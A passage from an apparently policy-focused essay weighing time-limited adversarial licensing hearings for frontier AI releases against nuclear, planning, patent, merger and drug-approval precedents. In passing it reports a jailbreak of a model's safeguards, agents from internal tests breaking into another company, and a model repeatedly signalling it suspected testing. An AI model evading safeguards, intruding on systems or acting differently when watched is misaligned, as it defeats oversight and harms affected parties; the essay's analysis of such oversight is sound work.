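Now shorten the hearing to 45 days, or a month and a half. One panel is enough and would be busy three-quarters of the time. The hearing uses a quarter of the model's useful life, and the decision leaves four and a half months in which to use the model. The result also improves with a longer useful life, such as the 14 months for which Anthropic offered Sonnet 4.5:

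| Hearing length | Useful life | Panels if *T* is 2 months | Share of life used | Time left after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | 4 | All of it | None |
| 8 months | 14 months | 4 | 57% | 6 months |
| 45 days | 6 months | 1 | 25% | 4.5 months |
| 45 days | 14 months | 1 | 11% | 12.5 months |

Assuming two months between releases understates the regulator's workload. Counting all its models, Anthropic averaged 25 days between releases in 2026. At that rate, the regulator would need about ten panels if hearings took eight months, and two if they took 45 days. Two might not be enough, because releases come in bunches. Anthropic released four models between 1 September and 7 October, so 45-day hearings on them would all have been open at once.

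Finding people to run the hearings is likely to be harder than paying for them. The NRC's estimates imply that each contested case would cost about $4 million, so 12 hearings in a year would cost roughly $48 million. By comparison, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power are worth up to $517 billion. Ten panels of three would need 30 judges for one developer, including 20 technical experts, and would have to recruit from a field in which the developers employ many of the specialists.

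Intervenors would face the same overlapping cases as the regulator, with much less money. A group that wanted to contest every Claude release would have to litigate two cases at a time if hearings took 45 days, and ten if they took eight months. It would probably choose a few and let the rest go through uncontested, as most nuclear applications do. The regulator would then need fewer panels, but which releases were contested would depend on what a few organisations could afford.

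A model's useful life depends partly on whether other developers also have to wait. The six-month figure assumes that better models keep coming out during the hearing. If all developers faced the same eight-month hearing, those models would be delayed too. With enough panels, the public would still get a new model every two months, and each would stay the newest for as long as it does now. But each would be eight months old when it was released, and its developer would have four newer ones waiting for approval. The delay would make approval worthless only if some rivals could avoid it.

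### Would a gate slow the release cycle?

The release interval is a business decision, so it should not be a constant in the arithmetic. Pichai said that Google was aiming to release models "almost at a monthly cadence". Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that companies choose to build systems faster than anyone can check them, because competition leaves too little time for checking. They propose that each developer publish two figures, its time to build and its time to check. A legislature could also use those figures to estimate *T* and *H* more accurately than it could from release notes.

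Google has shown that a developer can survive a long gap between flagship models, though not comfortably. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Pichai had promised for June, had still not appeared. Google's best model then ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, and Meta's chief AI officer publicly mocked the company. Google's changelog shows no general release of 3.5 Pro before Gemini 4 Argon came out in October. By 18 November the company was back in third place.

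If every release required a hearing, developers would have a reason to combine improvements into fewer releases. With a release every six months, eight-month hearings would occupy an average of only 1.3 panels at a time. But each release would be a bigger step with more to argue about, so the hearings might get longer. Less frequent releases would reduce the judges' workload, but they wouldn't shorten the eight-month wait for each decision.

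A short, predictable wait may have little effect on how often developers release models. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic had been releasing a model every 37 days on average since February, and from June to November it released one every 22 days. A company can finish one model while another is in its waiting period, so a fixed wait delays each release without necessarily increasing the time between releases. The comparison with licensing hearings is loose because the order is only a request and gives no opponent a chance to argue, and Anthropic may not have submitted every model. But it counts against the claim that any wait before release would halt releases.

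### Slowing down on purpose

People who think AI is advancing too fast would see fewer releases as a benefit. Senator Bernie Sanders has taken this position furthest in Congress. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that his September bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban superintelligent systems and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would also pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law.

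Some developers also want a slower pace, under certain conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic wrote in June that the world would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The extra time would go to safety research and to deciding how society should manage the change. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of frontier models, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

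This somewhat weakens the objection that releases would stop. An opponent of hearings has to show that fewer releases would be bad.

Still, hearings are a poor way to bring about a pause. The delay would depend on the number and complexity of the contentions opponents filed, so a fairly safe model with determined opponents could wait longer than a dangerous one that nobody could afford to contest. A legislature that wants a pause can set its length and exceptions directly. Using hearings this way would also give intervenors a reason to prolong them and give developers good reason to doubt that the judges were there to decide anything. The better case for a hearing is that it might find errors, and it has to finish in time for the developer to correct them.

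### Many releases are minor

Another reply is that most releases do not need a hearing. Neon scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than Carbon, which Google had made generally available eight days earlier. The main gains were in speed and in cost, which fell by about 17% per task. A full hearing on Neon would have repeated most of a hearing on Carbon. If a regulator held hearings only for major releases, *T* might rise from weeks to many months, and the number of panels would fall in proportion.

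A model released soon after its predecessor can still be a major advance. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 12 days after Opus 4.8. Fable scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, compared with 45.7% for Opus 4.8. The US government also restricted access to Fable within days because of its hacking ability, after researchers reportedly found a way around its safeguards.

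Benchmark scores also do not capture changes in safeguards. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic gave a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without the strict limits on biology and hacking. In November, Google offered approved security teams a more permissive version of Neon. A rule based on capability alone might treat such a version as a minor variant of an approved model, even though it would be far more useful to a criminal. The reply therefore works only if the regulator has a sound test for what is minor and someone can challenge a developer's claim to have passed it.

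### Competition and the cost of waiting

The most serious objection to slowing releases is that rivals would not have to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only so far, because of a perceived need to stay ahead of China, and that the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely. Anthropic likewise refuses to pause alone because, it argues, doing so would let the least cautious developers catch up.

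How much a hearing would help foreign rivals depends on the developer's lead and the length of the hearing. A developer four months ahead would lose its lead during an eight-month hearing, at least in the models it could sell, but would keep most of it during a 45-day hearing. The objection is therefore strong against anything like the nuclear timetable and much weaker against a hearing of a few weeks.

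A licensing law could also apply to foreign models sold in the country. In November 2026, Google Cloud began offering a new version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The United States could require Google to obtain a licence before hosting such a model, even if it had no power over DeepSeek. It could do little about people who download published weights and run them on their own machines. Foreign open-weight models are therefore the clearest example of rivals that can avoid licensing, and a long hearing might push users towards them while a model with better safeguards waits for approval.

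Even without foreign competition, a delay deprives people of whatever the new model does better. For example, Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. While judges considered such a model, attackers might find the same flaws by other means. But Anthropic and Google both give selected defenders early or special access, and a law could allow that to continue during a hearing on general release.

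The ratio *H*/*L* tends to overstate what users lose during a delay, since they still have the previous model. In a 45-day wait for Neon, Carbon's users would have missed out on one index point and a modest saving. Users of Opus 4.8 would have missed out on considerably more in the same wait for Fable 5. Large steps in capability are also the most likely to bring new dangers, so users would lose the most by waiting for the models that there is most reason to examine in a hearing.

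Finally, a hearing on general release would not stop the developer from using the model internally. Anthropic reports that AI does a growing share of its research and is speeding up the work. During an eight-month hearing, a company could use the unreleased model to build its successors, widening the gap between its own models and those available to the public. Competitors would do the same, so the race would continue out of public view. The hearing would also do nothing about harm before release, such as the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by agents from OpenAI's internal tests. A legislature could suspend internal use too, but it would have to exempt testing, because the parties would need the results for the hearing.

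## Time-limited challenges before release

A 45-day hearing would use up a quarter of a model's life if the model stayed useful for six months, and much less if customers kept it for a year. It is harder to say whether opponents and judges could do anything worthwhile in 45 days. A legislature that wanted a time-limited challenge would have to settle six points:

- when the clock starts, for example when testing begins or when the developer files a safety case
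- who may object
- how much support a contention needs before the board will hear it
- who has the burden of proof
- the date by which the board must decide
- the default rule if the board misses that date

The burden of proof matters more when time is short, because more questions will still be open at the end. Those open questions help the developer if the intervenor has to prove that a model is unsafe, but count against release if the developer has to prove that it is safe. Under nuclear law, an intervenor must produce enough evidence to put a point in dispute, and the applicant must then prove its case on that point.

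### Fixed clocks in planning, patent and merger law

Three existing systems put time limits on decisions worth large sums of money, with different answers on the six points:

| | British planning examination | US patent review | US merger review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | After a preliminary meeting | When the patent office agrees to hear the case | When the companies file |
| Who may object | Anyone who registers | Anyone except the patent's owner | Only the government |
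| Threshold | A short written statement | A reasonable likelihood of winning on at least one claim | None |
| Burden of proof | No fixed rule | On the challenger | On the government, in court |
| Time limit | 6 months | 12 months | 30 days |
| If time runs out | The project stays blocked | The patent stays in force | The merger may go ahead |

Britain's Planning Act 2008 set deadlines for reviewing major infrastructure projects, replacing open-ended inquiries like the one on Sizewell B. Inspectors have six months to examine a project and three months to write a recommendation, and a minister then has three months to decide. Most of the evidence is in writing, and the inspectors ask most of the questions at hearings.

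The energy company EDF used this procedure to seek approval for Sizewell C, next door to Sizewell B. The examination opened on 14 April 2021 and closed exactly six months later, whereas the Sizewell B inquiry had lasted more than two years. But the inspectors ran out of time before settling the basic question of where the plant would get its permanent water supply. They concluded that the case for approval was not made out without an answer. The minister approved the plant anyway in July 2022, after extending his own deadline twice.

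The whole process is still slow under the Act. In 2023 the National Infrastructure Commission, which advised the British government, reported that the average time to get consent had risen from 2.6 years in 2012 to 4.2 years in 2021. Most of that time passes before the examination, while developers consult the public and prepare documents that can withstand scrutiny.

In the United States, inter partes review lets a challenger ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel a patent. The owner has three months to respond, and the patent office has up to three more to decide whether to hear the case. The board must then rule within 12 months, or 18 if there is good cause, so a typical case takes about a year and a half. Congress did not say what happens if the board misses this deadline. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that, in a related procedure with a similar deadline, the board could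 still cancel a patent after the date had passed.

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the federal antitrust agencies and usually wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing in that time, the companies may merge. If the agencies want to know more, they can make a "second request" for documents, which stops the merger until 30 days after the companies have complied. They do this in only 2% or 3% of cases, but those investigations often take about a year. The government normally has to go to court to block a merger.

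In all three systems, the advertised limit covers only part of the work. A 45-day limit for AI would likewise mean little unless the law specified what the developer must have ready on the first day.

### A 45-day calendar

Suppose the law says that the clock starts when a developer files a complete safety case for a fixed version of a model. To save time, the regulator has already decided who has standing by keeping a register of approved intervenors. Each of them may file up to three contentions, and the board may admit up to three in total. Counting the filing as day 0, the calendar could look like this:

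| Days | Step | Function it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer files the safety case and opens a secure collection of its test records | Disclosure |
| 1–10 | Intervenors study the case, try out the model and file contentions | Motivated opponent |
| 11–14 | Developer and agency staff answer | Motivated opponent |
| 15–17 | Board decides which contentions to admit | Reasoned decision |
| 18–24 | Parties hand over the remaining relevant documents under oath | Disclosure |
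| 25–29 | Parties file written testimony | Motivated opponent |
| 30–33 | Parties file rebuttals | Motivated opponent |
| 34–36 | Board questions the witnesses in person | Questioning |
| 37–39 | Parties propose conditions for release | Reasoned decision |
| 40–45 | Board writes and publishes its decision | Reasoned decision |

The steps before the hearing phase take 17 days, compared with 127 on the NRC's new Standard track, and the hearing phase takes 28 days instead of 135.

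The time limit would weaken questioning less than other parts of the hearing. Three days of oral evidence is more than the two the judges needed at Levy County, and with only three contentions the board could go into some depth. The developer's engineers would still face questions they had not chosen.

Motivated opponents could still take part, but they would have to be established organisations. Ten days is enough for an organisation that already employs AI researchers and has read the developer's earlier safety cases. A group that first learned of the model from the filing notice would have little chance of finding an expert in time. A register of intervenors would also give more power to whoever controls it.

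Compelled disclosure is the weakest part of a time-limited challenge. After the initial filing, there is time for only one round of disclosure, without the monthly updates that the NRC requires, and a dispute over a missing document could use up the remaining time. The board would need a penalty it could apply immediately, such as stopping the clock or assuming that the missing document supports the intervenor.

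The board could write a reasoned decision on three contentions in six days, especially if it began drafting after the rebuttals. It could not examine the whole safety case, so an approval would mean only that the developer had answered those three objections. An appeal would either have to wait until after release or delay the release.

Most releases would probably take much less than 45 days. If nobody filed a contention by day 10 and the regulator's own staff had no objection, the regulator could allow the release on day 11. If the board rejected every contention, the developer could release the model on day 17.

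### Starting during testing

Developers could lose less time if the challenge began while they were still testing. For example, if a developer tests a model for 60 days before filing its safety case, and the 45-day challenge starts only after filing, release comes at least 105 days after testing began.

The challenge could instead be split into two stages. On the first day of testing, the developer files its test plan and security arrangements. Intervenors file contentions on the plan by day 15, and the board rules on them from the written filings by day 30. The developer files its results and safety case on day 60. Intervenors then have a week to raise objections based on the results, and the board holds a one-day hearing and decides by day 80. Compared with a single 45-day challenge after testing, this schedule cuts the developer's wait to 20 days and gives intervenors 80 days with the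 material.

An early start has another, probably more important advantage. If an intervenor complains on day 30 that the developer left out an important test, the developer still has a month to run it. If the complaint comes at the end of testing, the board can order the test only by delaying the release.

The drawback is that the version the board considers in the first month may differ from the one released. The developer would have to report significant changes, and the parties would argue about which ones were significant. The NRC accepted a similar problem when it decided to hold hearings during its staff's review.

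An early start can save at most the length of the testing period, and testing periods have become short. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

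Outside evaluators have said that short access before release limited their testing. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. It wrote that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" with only simple software around it, and that more effort would probably have drawn out better performance. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first got access to Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, less than two weeks before Anthropic released it. The model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

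If specialists could not reach a conclusion in that time, an intervenor with ten days to file contentions is unlikely to find a hidden fault by testing the model. It would mostly have to look for gaps and weak steps in the developer's evidence. That can still be useful. Apollo's reason for declining would make a good contention, since it casts doubt on any safety case that relies on the model's good behaviour in tests.

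### If the board misses the date

If release goes ahead by default when the board runs out of time, a developer gains by delaying. It can hand over documents late or produce far too many until the deadline passes, and the model is then released without a decision or reasons from the board. If release stays blocked by default, opponents have a motive to complicate the case, and an understaffed regulator can keep a product off the market without ever justifying it.

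A law could deal with some of this by holding each party responsible for the delays it causes. The clock would stop while a developer's disclosures were overdue, and an intervenor that missed a deadline would lose its contention. The law would also need to strictly limit the board's power to stop the clock for any other reason. Otherwise 45 days could turn into a year, as 30 days sometimes does in merger review.

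The default should also depend on whether anyone can undo the release. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the regulator could let release go ahead on day 45 while the board finishes its decision. Nobody can recall published weights, so it is better to block their release until the board decides. A hosted model can also cause irreversible harm, such as a successful cyberattack, so a legislature might want the stricter default for models above a certain level of hacking or biological capability.

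A default that blocks release needs its own end date. The law could give the board one extension of, say, 14 days and then require the regulator either to allow the release or to ask a court to stop it.

### Drug approvals made just before a deadline

The best-known evidence on how deadlines affect safety decisions comes from American drug regulation. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its reviews. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or within six for priority drugs.

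In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drug approvals bunched up in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of the company later withdrawing them for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Both estimates were very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

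The FDA responded that the deadlines were guidelines and that its managers could miss them. It also found mistakes in the data. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections and published new figures that summer, along with his raw data and a 151-page memo. He admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the figures before and after, for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005:

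| Share with a black box warning or withdrawal | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Approved near the deadline (88 drugs in the revised data) | 14% | 15% |
| Approved at other times (226 drugs in the revised data) | 3% | 5% |

The revised percentages represent about 13 drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other, so the finding depends on about two dozen drugs. A handful of corrections was enough to reduce the gap from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

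A larger, later study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, and matched near-deadline drugs with similar ones approved at other times. It still found a link between near-deadline approval and safety problems. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this was because officials facing a deadline had too little time to settle the warning label and the plan for managing risks. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that a missed deadline is obvious immediately and can cost an agency money, whereas the harm from a poor decision is hard to measure and may take years to appear.

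The FDA's side disputed the later study too. In a comment titled *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found several clear errors in its data and argued that it had left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had written one of the agency's replies in 2008, so he was defending his employer, but Carpenter had already conceded errors in the first data set.

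The bunching of decisions before deadlines looks well established, while an effect on safety is plausible but unproven. Reviewers may finish easy drugs early and leave difficult ones until last, in which case the deadline would not be the cause of later safety problems. Matching adjusts only for recorded differences between drugs, so it may not rule out this explanation.

AI hearings could face the same pressure, and clustered releases would make it worse, since several decisions could fall due in one week. If the explanation from the advisory committees is right, the details of an approval would suffer first, such as which safeguards a developer must keep running and what it must report. The calendar above therefore sets aside days 37 to 39 for conditions. A regulator could also publish the date of each decision alongside later incidents, so researchers would not have to reconstruct the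 data as Carpenter did.

### American proposals for a wait before release

In 2026 American politicians proposed waiting periods of similar length, but none of them would let outsiders contest a release.

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests. Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", whom they choose with the government. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that general release usually comes after that stage, so the public may wait considerably longer than 30 days.

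The length of the window was a political compromise. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a draft, leaked in May, that allowed up to 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it after talking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. None of these accounts mentions an estimate of how long the testing takes.

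The order explicitly rules out a licensing system. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so neither a developer nor a critic could use it to demand a hearing. A company that declines to take part faces no penalty, although the law firm Skadden warns that it may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

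Outsiders cannot even read the rules. In August, the White House said that it had finished the voluntary framework but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. One exemption did become known, for lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). These models may well be less dangerous, but a developer cannot withdraw them after a mistake.

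Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed a 45-day window for government access in his own bill. A Republican objection blocked the bill in the Senate on 29 September, but he promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The calendar above has to fit two opposing sides and a judgment into the same number of days.

A third group of proposals came from a broader bill that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and it would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge that decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises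 reporting by Reuters. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They had published no text by mid-September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled.

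The senators' plan comes closest to an adversarial hearing, since the company and the government would argue before a neutral judge. But only a blocked company could start the case. A court could therefore correct a decision to block a safe model, but nobody would have a right to challenge a decision to let a dangerous one through, which is the kind of mistake intervenors are meant to catch.

### Money, rivals and secret evidence

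Developers would have far more money and staff for a 45-day case than their opponents. The NRC expects an applicant to spend 3,025 hours on an average contested case under its new rules. A full-time worker puts in about 256 hours in 45 days, so a case of that size would need 12 people. The AI case would be narrower, but even a quarter of the work would take three people the full 45 days. Few campaign groups could spare them, especially for several releases in a row.

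Some governments have arranged funding for intervenors. Under an Ontario law in force from 1989 to 1996, companies proposing certain projects had to pay their opponents' reasonable costs in advance. California repays groups that make a substantial contribution to a utility case, but only afterwards. American law bars the NRC from paying intervenors. In a 45-day case, groups would need the money in advance, because they could not hire an expert within ten days using a repayment they might receive the next year. If an intervenor needed 1,500 hours of expert work at $300 an hour, that work would cost $450,000. A frontier developer could easily cover this through a filing fee. The regulator would then have to choose whom to fund, and groups might tailor their objections to its preferences.

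Competitors could abuse the procedure too. In 2015 the hedge fund manager Kyle Bass set up a company that challenged drug makers' patents while he bet that their shares would fall. One drug maker asked the patent board to punish this as an abuse, but the board refused because it held that a profit motive did not make a challenge improper. A rival AI developer could gain from even a few weeks' delay, and might pay a campaign group to file the challenge to keep its own name off it.

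A fixed date limits how much delay such a filing can cause. Some safeguards in the patent rules would also carry over. Challengers must name everyone with a real stake in the case, and after losing they generally cannot raise the same grounds again elsewhere. AI hearings would need to keep competitors' employees away from confidential documents, since seeing a rival's training methods could be worth more to them than the delay. But a legislature should hesitate to exclude rivals entirely, because they are among the few outsiders with the expertise to spot a serious error.

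Secret evidence is a bigger problem on a short timetable. The nuclear rules let vetted participants see protected information, but the background checks alone could take longer than 45 days, so the regulator would have to vet lawyers and experts in advance. Britain has used something similar since 1997 in immigration cases involving national security, where a vetted "special advocate" sees the secret material and argues for the excluded party. The advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that party after seeing the material, which weakens the defence, particularly on technical points that only the party understands. An intervenor in an AI hearing would have less of this problem, because the vetted person could be its own expert.

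### Free speech and due process

A developer that lost would probably argue that the licensing system violated its freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or language model output counts as speech. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to design any approval system on the assumption that it might. They expect a court to treat licensing as an "administrative prior restraint", a rule requiring official permission before speaking. American courts allow such rules if they provide clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and if the government has the burden of justifying a refusal.

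A fixed decision date helps with promptness. In a 1971 case about customs officers who seized allegedly obscene pictures, the Supreme Court held that the government had to start court proceedings within 14 days and finish them within 60 more. By that rough yardstick, a 45-day administrative decision does not look excessive, although a court case would take additional time.

A default rule that blocked release indefinitely would be much harder to defend, and so would requiring the developer to prove safety at every stage. A law could avoid the second problem by shifting the burden between stages. The developer would have to answer each admitted contention before the board, but if the regulator then refused approval, the regulator would have to justify the refusal in court. Anthropic's legislative proposal would put the burden on the government earlier, by requiring it to get a court order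 before blocking a model.

Mark and Scher add that a court might not require these safeguards if the rules took no account of what a model says. Rules about hacking by AI agents might qualify, since they concern conduct. Rules against giving instructions for biological weapons probably would not, because testing a model for such instructions means examining the content of its answers. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which Mark and Scher write that governments rarely manage. For biological weapons, they see a helpful precedent in a 2010 Supreme Court decision that upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent attack. They warn that some courts might find the danger of losing control of AI too abstract.

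They see little risk from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires a fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. But they recommend that the law specify what a developer is entitled to and from what moment. The classified tests in Trump's order could create a due process problem. If the government blocked a model because of a test result the developer could not see, the developer would have a strong argument that it had no chance to answer. An open hearing would reduce that risk.

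### Whether AI could speed up the work

AI models can already read thousands of pages in minutes, and both sides in a hearing would use them. The models could search a developer's disclosures for results that contradict the safety case, check whether the developer's figures agree with the underlying records, or rerun some of its tests. A person can verify their findings by opening the document or repeating the calculation. Using models would help intervenors most, since they have the fewest people to read the documents, and it makes the ten-day deadline for filing contentions somewhat more realistic.

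Models have done badly at a different kind of task, judging whether a safety argument is sound. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from random guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

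The results are a good reason not to let models decide which contentions to admit or draft the board's findings, even though a board under pressure would most want help with those steps. The comparison is imperfect, because a model deciding a contention would have both sides' evidence, unlike one choosing between research proposals.

AI could also add to the board's work. A model can write a plausible contention with citations in a few minutes, so requiring only a supported claim would no longer keep out weak objections. The limit of three contentions per intervenor would help, as would requiring a named expert to swear to each one and answer questions about it. Intervenors would also worry about using these tools, because the most capable ones come from the companies whose applications they would be contesting.

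## One hearing for a family of models

If each of Google's four Gemini 4 models had faced a separate 45-day challenge, all four challenges would have been open at once. A legislature could instead hold one full hearing on the first model and license later ones without another if they differ little from it. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and medical software already do something like this, with mixed results.

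### Certifying a reactor design

Part 52 of the NRC's regulations, adopted in 1989, separates the approval of a reactor's design from the approval of a particular plant:

1. A vendor submits a design without naming a site.
2. The NRC staff and a committee of expert advisers review it.
3. The NRC proposes a rule certifying the design and takes public comments.
4. The final rule certifies the design.
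5. A power company applies for a licence to build and operate a reactor of that design at a particular site.
6. Opponents can request a contested hearing on anything the certification left open.
7. When the plant is nearly finished, the company must show that it passes the tests listed in the licence. Opponents can request another hearing if they have evidence that it does not.

Issue finality takes effect at step 6, where the licensing board must treat every matter settled in the certification as resolved. An intervenor therefore cannot argue that the certified cooling system is inadequate. The board can still hear disputes about earthquakes and floods at the site, the emergency plan, most environmental effects, the company's competence and any departure from the certified design. At Levy County, the judges heard evidence about groundwater and wetlands, but not about the reactor's basic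 design.

An opponent who wants to reopen a settled matter must show special circumstances or ask the NRC to change the rule. Under its own rules, the NRC can change a certified design only for listed reasons, such as protecting public health, correcting a material error, or achieving a safety gain large enough to justify the cost.

The NRC certifies designs by making rules, so the public can comment but has no right to a contested hearing. A design can therefore become final even if no opponent has seen the vendor's internal documents or had its engineers questioned. A court judgment, by contrast, normally prevents people from reopening an issue only if they took part in the first case and the court actually decided that issue. An AI law could borrow the second condition and make final only the issues a board had decided after hearing both sides.

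### How long the AP1000 took

Westinghouse's AP1000, the design chosen for Levy County and Vogtle, shows how much time certification can take and how much it leaves to do:

| Approval | Application | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | March 2002 | January 2006 | 3 years 10 months |
| Amended design | May 2007 | December 2011 | 4 years 7 months |
| Vogtle licence | March 2008 | February 2012 | 3 years 10 months |
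| Levy County licence | July 2008 | October 2016 | 8 years 3 months |
| Turkey Point licence | June 2009 | April 2018 | 8 years 9 months |

The amendment took longer than the original certification, partly because Westinghouse redesigned the building that shields the reactor. In October 2009 the NRC told the company that it had not shown the new structure could withstand the required loads. The power companies were applying for licences at the same time, so they were relying on a design that was still changing.

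Certification did not catch everything. Engineers later found that less condensed steam would flow back to the emergency cooling system than the designers had calculated, and the NRC could not license Levy County until this fault was corrected. At Vogtle, the owner needed well over 100 licence amendments during construction.

The AP1000 reactor's licensing history suggests that making a design approval final limits what opponents can contest later, since opponents at five sites could not each demand a new hearing on the whole reactor. It is only weak evidence that approving a design once makes later approvals fast.

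### The 2026 proposal for microreactors

Microreactors produce at most a few tens of megawatts, and some would arrive in shipping containers. Their makers hope to build them in large numbers, which would send the NRC far more applications than it is used to. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), proposed in May as a new Part 57, is the closest nuclear equivalent to licensing frequent AI releases.

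A company could file one application for any number of reactors of "essentially the same design", at named sites or across a large area. The NRC would do one safety review and, if someone contested the application, could hold one hearing. It expects to be able to issue an operating licence 6 to 12 months after accepting an application, if the application is complete, the builder is on time and any contentions are settled quickly. Once the NRC had approved the design, the area and the operating plans, it could license a reactor to run within days of the company choosing the exact site.

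The company could also request "generic finality", which would mean that later applicants using the same design had to defend only what was new about their site or their company. If they departed from the approved design, they would have to analyse the departure, and opponents could litigate it like any other issue. According to the agency's summary, *Proposed Part 57*, companies could start construction before getting a permit if the design had already been built and operated.

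The NRC decided not to adapt Part 52 for these reactors, partly because the hearing at step 7 could extend the timetable. It also limited the new system to reactors that could do relatively little harm. An applicant would have to show that a severe accident would expose a person outside the site to no more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan. The reactor could hold no more than ten metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium.

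The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* supports the proposal as an attempt to match regulatory burden to actual risk. The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia oppose much of it. In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), they argue that generic finality would protect designs from later challenges without the rigour the NRC applies when it settles issues generically under other rules. They also object that applicants could write some of their own definitions and choose their own design standards, and that nobody yet operates a microreactor commercially. The most advanced private demonstration reached a self-sustaining reaction only in June 2026, at essentially zero power.

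They have a good point about experience. Finality makes most sense when the regulator already understands the design, but the NRC would be granting it to some of the first reactors of their kind. A regulator would face the same problem with frontier models, which would not qualify for a fast track reserved for low-hazard products.

The attorneys general also complain of inadequate notice. A person who lives near a future site may have no reason to join the first case, and by the time a company picks the site, the design is final. This matters less for AI because a general release reaches the whole country at once, so most people whom a later version might affect could have objected to the first one.

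Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to issue the final rule, but another rule came first. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reports that applicants can now reuse test data from reactor demonstrations run by the energy and defence departments, while the NRC still judges the safety of the commercial project for itself. An AI regulator could similarly let developers reuse evidence from the last hearing for models that fall outside a family, but the board would reach a new conclusion.

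Part 57 is an inexact match for AI because it speeds up the approval of more copies of one design at new sites. An AI developer can copy an approved model at almost no cost and would need no permission to do so. The developer wants approval for a changed design, and the nuclear equivalent is the AP1000 amendment, which took four years and seven months.

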